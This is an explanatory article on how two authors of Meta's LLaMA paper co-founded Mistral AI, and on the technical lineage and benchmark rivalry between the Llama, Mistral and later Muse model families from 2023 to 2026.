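# Mistral AI, Meta and the LLaMA Models

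## How two authors of Meta's LLaMA paper came to found Mistral AI

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three researchers founded it in Paris in 2023: Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. At Meta, Lample and Lacroix had co-written the paper on LLaMA, the first of a family of models that outsiders could download and run. Mistral also became known for downloadable models, which competed directly with Meta's. In September 2026 investors valued Mistral at €21 billion. By then, Meta had replaced Llama with a series called Muse.

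### Weights, tokens and open models

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Most tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. To make each prediction, a computer runs the text through a calculation with billions of learned numbers. People usually call these numbers "parameters" when counting them and "weights" when talking about storing, copying or publishing them.

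Training, which sets a model's weights, is the expensive part of making it. For the largest LLaMA model, training took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors. It produced 65.2 billion weights, which take up roughly 130 gigabytes at two bytes each; the smallest LLaMA model takes up about 13 gigabytes. Anyone who gets the file can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards without paying for the original training, and nobody can take the file back.

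The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send in text and receive text back. An open-weight model has weights that people outside the company can download, whatever the licence then lets them do. "Open-source AI" is a stricter and disputed term. It requires at least the freedom to use, study, change and share the model, and some people would also require the training data. Mistral's founders, Meta and most journalists say "open source" for almost anything with downloadable weights, so many of their statements sound stronger than they are.

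Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and is now called Fundamental AI Research. It opened a Paris site in 2015, where a small team later did much of the work on LLaMA.

### LLaMA, its licence and the leak

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) presented four models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Its fourteen authors trained them on between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. It also ran on a single graphics processor, which a university group or a hobbyist could afford.

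On 24 February 2023, Meta announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023), but the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. It gave preventing misuse as a reason for these restrictions. LLaMA was therefore open-weight only in a limited sense, and by the usual standards it was not open source.

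The restriction held for a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, The Verge Today recounts, and copies spread. One person filed a request on Meta's code page to add the link, CyberScoop reported. A Meta spokesperson said the company aims to share models like LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate them.

### The founders and their first money

By then, Mensch, Lample and Lacroix had known one another for about ten years. They met as students at École Polytechnique and École Normale Supérieure, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023), in which the American venture fund Lightspeed explained its investment. Mensch took a doctorate in machine learning and brain imaging and spent two years on mathematics. He then worked at DeepMind for two and a half years, as he recalled in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*. His work there included Chinchilla,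 a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Lample had been at Meta for seven years and Lacroix for more than eight.

The McKinsey interview also describes all three as living in Silicon Valley before they went home to start a company. This is probably wrong, since Fortune reports that Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris laboratory, and FAIR's LLaMA team was also in Paris.

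It is not entirely clear when each founder left his previous employer. The best list is in Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, compiled from LinkedIn profiles in May 2025. It says Lample left Meta in "early 2023" and Lacroix in June. Yet the founders already described Lacroix as a former Meta employee in *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), which they showed to investors in spring 2023 (2024 is the year of a later online copy; the text mentions Italy's April 2023 ban on ChatGPT as current news). Notice periods in France can run to three months, so he may have stopped working at Meta well before his contract ended. In his 2024 interview, Mensch said only that he had left DeepMind about a year earlier.

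Mistral AI's founding is usually dated to 28 April 2023. The company's published history gives only the month, but it says that the first employee started on 5 June and that the seed round, a start-up's first large financing, followed on 13 June. Smith and Lewin (2023) obtained the investor memo for the news site Sifted, and the title of their article, *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, implies a founding in mid-May, four weeks before the round. They may have counted from the start of operations.

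Mistral raised €105 million, a remarkable sum for a company with no product and almost no staff. Lightspeed led the round, and the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt joined it. The reported valuation was about €240 million. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, helped the founders with introductions and persuaded Lightspeed to lead, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). The memo lists him in the founding team with Alan's technology chief, Charles Gorintin, and Cédric O, who was the French minister for digital affairs until 2022.

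The investors were paying for experience. The founders argued in the memo that only a few small teams had built such models, and that the people in those teams were now the "limiting factor" for anyone who wanted to enter the market. One investor told Smith and Lewin that this scarcity was a key reason for backing the founders. The memo introduces Lample as the lead of Llama and Lacroix as its technical lead, and Lightspeed repeated the claim. The founders and Lightspeed both had an interest in stating it strongly. Touvron and colleagues named no leader in the paper, although they listed Lample last, where machine-learning papers often place the senior author, and gave his address as one of five for correspondence. Lacroix is listed sixth of fourteen.

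### Why they left, and why open models

Mensch told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that the three had long been thinking of starting a company and were "waiting for the hour", which came with GPT. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and suddenly there was a market for their skills.

In the memo, the founders argued that most of the value in generative AI would go to whoever built the models, and that the builders were all American and mostly closed. A bank or hospital that used a closed model had to send its data to a system it could not inspect, often under foreign jurisdiction. Mistral would give customers the weights so that they could run the model on their own machines and connect it more deeply to their own software. It would also publish some models under a permissive licence. The founders called openness an "ideological differentiator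 from OpenAI", but they also expected it to encourage outside developers to build on the models, make the company known to businesses, and help it recruit sought-after researchers.

They never promised to publish everything. The memo reserves "the strongest and most specialised models" for negotiated access. When Mistral put its best models behind a paid service in 2024, many people thought the company had changed its mind. Mensch told TIME that it had always intended to publish some models and charge for others, which is consistent with the memo.

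Mistral AI took a loftier tone in public. *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published with the company's first model that September, warned of an "emerging AI oligopoly" and presented open models as a defence against censorship and bias. The founders surely believed some of this. Although the memo was also a sales pitch, it is better evidence of their reasons in spring 2023 because they wrote it before they had a public to address.

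Neither text contains much of a grievance against Meta. The closest is a remark that the first five recruits, all from large technology companies, were glad to leave employers that "undergo constant reorganisations". The founders named no company, but Meta reshuffled its AI teams in 2023. The memo mentions Llama mainly as a credential and as something to beat. Mensch told Gil that he and his co-founders saw a community building on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, thought the model "wasn't good enough" and chose that size for their own first model. In the spring of 2023, Meta's licence also prevented anyone from building a business on LLaMA, whereas Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use with few conditions. None of the founders has said that the licence restriction made them leave, but it left room for the product they were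 pitching.

### Where the fourteen authors went

By May 2025, eleven of the LLaMA paper's fourteen authors, including Lample and Lacroix, had left Meta, and five of the eleven worked at Mistral.

| Author | Left Meta | Employer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Lample | early 2023 | Mistral (co-founder) |
| Edouard Grave | February 2023 | Kyutai |
| Gautier Izacard | March 2023 | Microsoft AI |
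| Armand Joulin | May 2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Timothée Lacroix | June 2023 | Mistral (co-founder) |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | June 2023 | Mistral |
| Thibaut Lavril | June 2023 | Mistral |
| Eric Hambro | November 2023 | Anthropic |
| Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 | Cohere |
| Baptiste Rozière | August 2024 | Mistral |
| Naman Goyal | February 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Hugo Touvron | – | Meta |
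| Xavier Martinet | – | Meta |
| Faisal Azhar | – | Meta |

*Departure dates and employers as listed by Business Insider.*

Half of the LLaMA paper's authors had left Meta by the end of June 2023, about four months after it came out. The eleven who eventually left had spent an average of more than five years at the company.

Of the five in the Mistral group, only Rozière joined within the 18 months before May 2025, though some reports wrongly say that all five did. The other four had left Meta by June 2023. "Mistral 7B", the paper on the company's first model, lists all four among its eighteen authors.

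Florian Bressand, Mistral's chief business officer, told CNBC in early 2024 that more than half of the team behind Llama now worked for Mistral. When TIME put this to Mensch that May, he did not correct it and answered that at first "we hired our friends". Only four of the LLaMA paper's fourteen authors were at Mistral when Bressand spoke, and Rozière's later move from Meta made it five, or 36 per cent. Bressand may have meant a wider team than the paper's authors, and other former Meta researchers did join Mistral, so a count of authors understates the movement between the two companies. Still, "more than half" is hard to credit without a list of names.

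Meta said very little about this. Asked about the departures, a spokesperson pointed Business Insider to a post on X about the authors who had left. The same week, Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* that Meta had split its AI organisation into a product group and a group for Llama and other core models, and left FAIR separate. Meta presented the change as a way to work faster, and no executives left as part of it.

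Meta dissolved the Llama group within months, The Next Web (2026) reported. Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director, then left Meta and raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. Like Mistral, AMI Labs is in Paris and drew founders from Meta's AI research staff, who made up almost all of its founding team.

### Did Mistral come out of Meta?

People often say that Mistral AI came out of Meta, which is a fair description of where most of its founders' experience came from. The three founders had worked a combined total of about 18 years at Meta and DeepMind, with about 15 of those years at Meta. Two of the first people to join them also came straight from working on the LLaMA paper.

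But Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind, and in some accounts he started the company. Rojas (2025), in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, writes that Mensch set it up and the other two joined him, though Mensch himself speaks of a shared plan. Before Mistral existed, Mensch had also contributed to the Chinchilla research, which Touvron and colleagues wrote had inspired their approach to training LLaMA.

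Mistral was not a corporate spin-off either, in which the parent company usually keeps shares or licenses its technology. Meta is not among the investors named in the seed round or the prominent later backers, who include Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Samsung. Meta could hold a small undisclosed stake, but nothing suggests that it does. The founders mentioned no licence from Meta in their memo, though one would have been a selling point, and Mensch told Gil that the team had to build "the entire stack from scratch", from the data to the training code.

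That is the company's own word, and it covers only code and data. In the memo, the founders openly told investors that their experience training large models meant they could train 10 to 100 times more efficiently than published methods allowed.

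## What Mistral's models took from LLaMA

Lample, Lacroix and their colleagues could have brought know-how, LLaMA's architecture or its trained weights from Meta to Mistral. Outsiders have to infer know-how from who worked on what and from the team's later choices. Architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of a model's calculations, is easier to check because developers of open-weight models publish it in a configuration file. Weights are in principle the easiest to check, because training normally starts from random numbers and two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if their designs match. A model that starts from another model's weights usually stays recognisably close to them.

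### Small models, trained for longer

Before 2022, developers with more computing power mostly built bigger models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but both learned from only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked whether this was the best use of computing power in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper. Mensch was one of four authors who shared equal credit, and another author, Diego de Las Casas, later co-wrote the Mistral 7B paper.

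The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Loss is lowest when $N$ and $D$ both grow roughly with the square root of compute. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 205 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla,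 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

Touvron and colleagues objected that the Chinchilla rule minimises only training compute. A developer trains a model once, but its users may run it for years, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. The rule recommends about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but they found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. They trained their smallest LLaMA model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, or about 149 per parameter.

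The small LLaMA took about 4 × 10²² operations to train, over three times as many as the 10-billion-parameter model would need under the Chinchilla rule. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the small LLaMA saves about 6.6 billion operations per token. If the two models were equally good, these savings would offset the extra training after roughly 4 trillion tokens of use. A single laboratory might never use a model that much, but the many people who download a popular one could do so together. The small LLaMA also needs a third less memory for its weights, which may matter more to someone with one graphics card.

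The Chinchilla and LLaMA papers disagree less than this suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that smaller models take less compute to run, although they left that saving out of the quantity they minimised. The largest LLaMA model has 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter, which is almost exactly what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Only the smaller LLaMA models went far beyond it.

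Mistral's first model continued this approach. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) wrote that research on scaling had concentrated on capability and training cost, and that the problem is really "3 dimensional" because the cost of running a model matters too. This is almost the same objection as LLaMA's, and Mensch is a co-author of *Mistral 7B*. When Mistral AI announced the model, it listed the smallest models to have passed 60 per cent on MMLU: Gopher with 280 billion parameters, Chinchilla with 70 billion, Llama 2 with 34 billion and now Mistral 7B.

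Still, anyone could have read the LLaMA paper and done the same. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such deliberate overtraining as an ordinary way to get a small model that takes little compute to run. Four of LLaMA's authors also worked on Mistral 7B, which is stronger evidence of inherited know-how. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, so how far it took the idea is unknown.

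### Mistral 7B beside Llama 2 7B

LLaMA and Mistral 7B are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

Touvron and colleagues made three main changes to the 2017 design:

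- **RMSNorm pre-normalisation.** Before each step, the model divides the list of numbers by its root mean square (a measure of its typical size), which keeps the values in a steady range and makes training more stable. The original transformer normalised after each step. The LLaMA team took the new position from GPT-3 and the formula from a 2019 paper by Zhang and Sennrich.
- **SwiGLU.** The feed-forward step computes two versions of its input and multiplies them together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Shazeer proposed this in 2020, and Google used it in its PaLM model. It needs three tables of weights where the older design needed two, so the LLaMA team made the step a third narrower.
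- **Rotary embeddings.** Attention by itself ignores word order. With this method, the model rotates the numbers it compares by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the result reflects how far apart two tokens are. Su and colleagues published it in 2021, and the LLaMA team credited an open model, GPT-Neo, for the idea of using it.

None of these parts came from Meta. The LLaMA team combined them in a strong model that many people could study and copy.

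Jiang and colleagues presented Mistral 7B as Llama with "a few changes" and described only those changes. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) includes a printout showing much of Llama 2 7B's configuration, which can be compared with the one Jiang and colleagues published for Mistral 7B.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 |
| Numbers per token (width) | 4,096 | 4,096 |
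| Query heads | 32 | 32 |
| Key-value heads | 32 | 8 |
| Size of each head | 128 | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | about 11,000 | 14,336 |
| Context length in tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Attention window in tokens | whole context | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary in tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 |

The biggest difference is in the key-value heads. Attention runs in several parallel heads. In each head, the model computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for every earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. A model writes one token at a time, so the software keeps the earlier keys and values in a cache in memory. Llama 2 7B has a separate set of keys and values for each of its 32 query heads, while in Mistral 7B each group of four query heads shares one set. Researchers at Google described this method, grouped-query attention,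 in *GQA* (2023) as a middle way between a separate set for each head and a single set for all of them.

The saving is easy to work out. At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, so for each token Llama 2 7B stores

$$2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes,}$$

where the first 2 stands for a key and a value, followed by the layers, the key-value heads, the size of each head and the bytes per number. For 4,096 tokens that comes to 2 GiB. With 8 key-value heads it is 0.5 GiB, so a server can keep four times as many conversations of that length in the same memory.

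Mistral also used sliding-window attention, which lets a token in each layer draw directly on only the last 4,096 tokens. The cache can therefore stop growing at 4,096 tokens and overwrite its oldest entries. For a 32,000-token sequence, this cuts the cache to an eighth of its size, on top of the saving from grouped-query attention. Older text can still have an indirect effect, because the tokens inside the window have already taken in information from earlier tokens. Over 32 layers, information could in theory travel about 131,000 tokens.

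Mistral 7B has fewer key-value heads than Llama 2 7B, which also removes about 25 million weights per layer. Its wider feed-forward step adds about 41 million per layer, so Mistral 7B has about 7.2 billion parameters in total, compared with about 6.7 billion for Llama 2 7B.

Mistral did not invent sliding-window attention or grouped-query attention. Its paper cites work on sliding windows from 2019 and 2020. Meta had used grouped-query attention in its 34- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models two months before Mistral 7B came out (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Lachaux and Lavril co-wrote both papers, so they may well have known about Meta's tests of the method, but Google had already published it in May. Mistral later moved away from sliding windows, which are off by default in Mistral 3.1, according to Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*.

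### The miqu leak

At least one Mistral model was probably built on Meta's weights. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Early testers found the model about as good as Mistral's best, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

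VentureBeat reported that Mensch soon confirmed the model was Mistral's and said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He wrote that Mistral, wanting to start work with a few customers quickly, "retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. He said pretraining finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released Mistral 7B.

"Retrained from" could mean that Mistral trained Meta's weights further on its own data (continued pretraining), or that it copied the design of Llama 2 70B and trained new weights from random numbers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* says that Mistral trained the model "based on" Llama 2, which does not settle the matter.

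Continued pretraining is the more natural reading, and it better fits the short schedule. Meta needed 1.72 million processor-hours to train Llama 2 70B, which it released on 18 July 2023, 71 days before Mistral finished. To repeat that training in 71 days, Mistral would have needed about 1,000 of the same processors running continuously from the first day. It was also working on Mistral 7B during those weeks, and Mensch's account implies that it got its full cluster later. Mistral could still have trained the model from random weights by using newer processors or less text. Comparing the leaked weights with Meta's should settle the question, since quantising would reduce any similarity without hiding it, but neither outlet mentions such a test.

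Unlike the first LLaMA, Llama 2 was available for commercial use, and companies could modify it and distribute the result. They had to include Meta's licence and an attribution notice, and could not use the model or its output to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Mistral could therefore sell a modified Llama 2, but could not release one under Apache 2.0. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the leaked files, but he left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

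VentureBeat's article also seems to describe Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's best downloadable model at the time, as a retrained Llama 2. Mensch's statement doesn't support that, because it concerns only the leaked model. Mistral says it built the data pipeline and training code for Mistral 7B from scratch. That doesn't strictly rule out borrowed weights in Mistral 7B, but the model's architecture makes them unlikely. Llama 2 7B's key and value tables are four times the size of Mistral 7B's, and its feed-forward tables are narrower, so the weights would not fit. The Google researchers showed that a developer can shrink key and value tables by averaging several heads and then training a little more. But Mistral would also have had to enlarge every feed-forward table, and there is no sign that it did either.

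### What the models read

The two 7-billion-parameter models are so similar in design that architecture can hardly explain why Mistral 7B beat even Llama 2 13B on every benchmark its developers ran. Grouped-query attention and sliding-window attention mainly save memory and time. Most of the improvement probably came from better training text, more of it, or both, but Mistral has kept its training data secret.

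For the first LLaMA, Meta published the full recipe:

| Source | Share of training text |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an archive of web pages (English) | 67% |
| C4, a cleaned selection from Common Crawl | 15% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia, in 20 languages | 4.5% |
| Books (Project Gutenberg and Books3) | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% |

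Touvron and colleagues also explained how they filtered the web pages. They removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, then trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. They trained the model on most of the text once, but on the books about twice.

Project Gutenberg's books are in the public domain. The Books3 collection included pirated copies of books still in copyright, although the LLaMA paper calls it only "publicly available". In July 2023, several authors sued Meta over Books3 in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Llama 2 paper, published later that month, no longer lists the sources of the training data. It describes the data as "a new mix of publicly available online data" and says that none came from Meta's own products.

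Mistral disclosed even less. Jiang and colleagues did not describe their pretraining data and said only that they had made the chat version with public datasets from Hugging Face. More than two years later, the European Open Source AI Index (*Mistral Large 3*, 2026) found no training code for that model and no information about its data. The training data entries in NVIDIA's model card, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, read "Undisclosed".

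The secrecy also makes it harder to trace know-how. Filtering web text well takes a lot of trial and error, and the people who had done it for LLaMA could use that experience at Mistral without copying any files. The quality of the text also affects how long a model should train. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind results, cites a finding that better data lowers the optimal number of training tokens per parameter. Without Mistral's data or token count, outsiders can't tell how much its approach resembled Meta's.

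### From Llama's design to DeepSeek's

By December 2025, Mistral was following a different design. Mistral Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward step consists of many separate blocks, called "experts", and the model routes each token through a few of them. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token.

The reports are right about the architecture. Raschka examined the published files and found that the language part of Large 3 has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, which a Chinese laboratory had released a year earlier, except that Mistral had halved the number of experts and doubled their size. The two models are also close in size. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and Raschka puts Large 3 without its image-reading part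 at 673 billion and 39 billion. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, also built the small helper model that speeds up Large 3 directly on their code for DeepSeek's models.

Large 3's weights probably did not come from DeepSeek. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says the company trained the model "from scratch" on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 processors, and does not mention DeepSeek. Raschka also thinks Mistral probably trained it from scratch, because it uses Mistral's own tokenizer, the tool that divides text into tokens. A company that started from DeepSeek's weights would have had good reason to keep DeepSeek's tokenizer. The two models' experts also differ in size, which makes simple copying unlikely.

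Some of LLaMA's design remains in Large 3, since DeepSeek V3 also uses RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Most open-weight models now use these parts too, so finding them in a model is no longer much evidence of a link to Meta. Large 3 replaces Mistral 7B's grouped-query attention with DeepSeek's method, which compresses the keys and values in the attention cache.

Mistral has since replaced Large 3. Mistral AI's documentation page for the model, *Mistral Large 3* (2025), marks it as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs users to Large 4. The new model has about a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 NVIDIA processors in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the number of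 processors at 3,800 and writes that the model has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. 128 is also half of DeepSeek V3's 256 experts, so Mistral may have kept part of the layout of Large 3.

Mistral now uses the origins of Mistral Large 4 as a selling point. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* says that the company trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure, "with clear lineage from inception to release". This is meant to reassure governments and companies that do not want to depend on American or Chinese technology. Since late October, outsiders have been able to download the weights and look for signs that Mistral started from another company's model. They will not be able to determine from the weights alone where the training text came from, or whether other companies' models wrote some of it.

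## How the two model families competed, 2023 to 2026

Meta and Mistral led in downloadable models for only about a year after Mistral's first release, and during that time each compared its new models with the other's. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight models since 2023. Six of the seven models up to July 2024 came from Meta or Mistral. Of the next eleven, up to August 2026, ten are Chinese and one is from OpenAI.

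| Date | Model | Parameters (active) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Llama licence |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (13) | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion (39) | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Llama licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Llama licence |
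| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Research licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17) | Llama licence |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | undisclosed | closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion (41) | Apache 2.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Muse Spark | undisclosed | closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42) | Muse licence |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion (49) | Mistral Ecosystem licence |

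### Mistral 7B to Mistral Large 2

Mistral released Mistral 7B ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2, and compared the two. Mistral 7B scored 60.1 per cent on MMLU, against 55.6 per cent for Llama 2 13B, a model nearly twice its size. Mistral ran all the tests itself, which is a reason for caution, but its figure for Llama 2 13B was slightly higher than the 54.8 per cent Meta had published, so it does not seem to have put Llama 2 at a disadvantage. The announcement's headline claim of a win on "all benchmarks" was a little too strong. Jiang and colleagues wrote further down that the two models were level on tests of factual knowledge, probably because a small model has less room to store facts.

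Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and compared it with Llama 2 70B, again running the tests itself. The two models nearly tied on MMLU, where Mixtral scored 70.6 per cent and Llama 69.9, but Mixtral used only 13 billion parameters for each token and so needed about a fifth of the arithmetic. It had a clearer lead on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, scoring 40 per cent to Llama's 29.

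Both companies were still well behind OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis later averaged results from four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of the period was 100. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's cheap model, scored 75.7.

Meta responded with Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, the day after Mistral announced the larger Mixtral 8x22B. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Llama 2. This time Meta chose the comparisons. In its tests, the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 68.4 per cent on MMLU, against 58.4 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, ending Mistral's lead among small models after less than seven months. Llama 3 70B also scored higher than Mixtral 8x22B, by 79.5 per cent to 77.7.

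On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had published. Mistral Large 2 came out the next day. Mistral reported that its model wrote code about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a third of the parameters, and stressed that the smaller model was much easier to run. Mistral's documentation lists a memory requirement of 297 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Llama's weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte processors could hold. But for most businesses Meta's model was now the more open of the two, because they could use it commercially without asking, while Mistral's licence allowed only research and other non-commercial use.

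How close Llama 3.1 405B came to the best closed models depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index designed to compare models over several years, and counted the days between each open-weight release and the first closed model to reach the same score. The gap for Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days, which dates the closed model to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Raschka's chart begins that month, so an earlier closed model may have reached the score first. SemiAnalysis scored Llama 3.1 405B at 86 points and GPT-4o at 95.5, and found that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was China's DeepSeek V3, in December 2024.

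### Llama 4 and Meta's closed turn

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. An unreleased "experimental" chat version had earned this rank. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta when Llama 4 came out, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

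A month later, Mistral said that its new Medium 3 beat Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral had made its name with open models, but Medium 3 was closed, although business customers could arrange to run it on their own servers. Maverick could be downloaded, but Meta's terms gave companies based in the EU no right to use it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the disappointment by building a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg had published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

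The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in spring 2026 without downloadable weights. By 2 September Meta had released four Muse Spark models in five months, and the latest, version 1.3, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models from Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The ranking was for a variant that only Meta's partners could use. Judged by results, Meta's decision to withhold the weights had worked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it planned to publish the weights of 1.3.

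Meta did publish the weights of another model, on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model for coding and long tasks that also reads images and fits on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Only a compressed copy would fit, because the model needs more than 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

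Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, notes that Meta had introduced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days before Muse Spark Open. He thinks Muse Spark Open is the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. He is probably right, since the file name of the picture in Meta's announcement includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". In an interview relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), Wang said that Meta does not usually release its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but intends to keep publishing good ones. Mistral's founders had told investors something similar in 2023.

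### Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October, describing it as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe", and promised the weights by the end of the month. Nine days later, Meta published a model that scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index, and its weights were available before Mistral's.

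The index combines many tests, which Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs itself. The company changed the tests in October, so scores from before and after are on different scales.

| Model | Mid-October 2026 | 29 October 2026 (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 46 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 45 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 32 |
| Muse Spark Open | 39 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 (preview) | 26 (final) |

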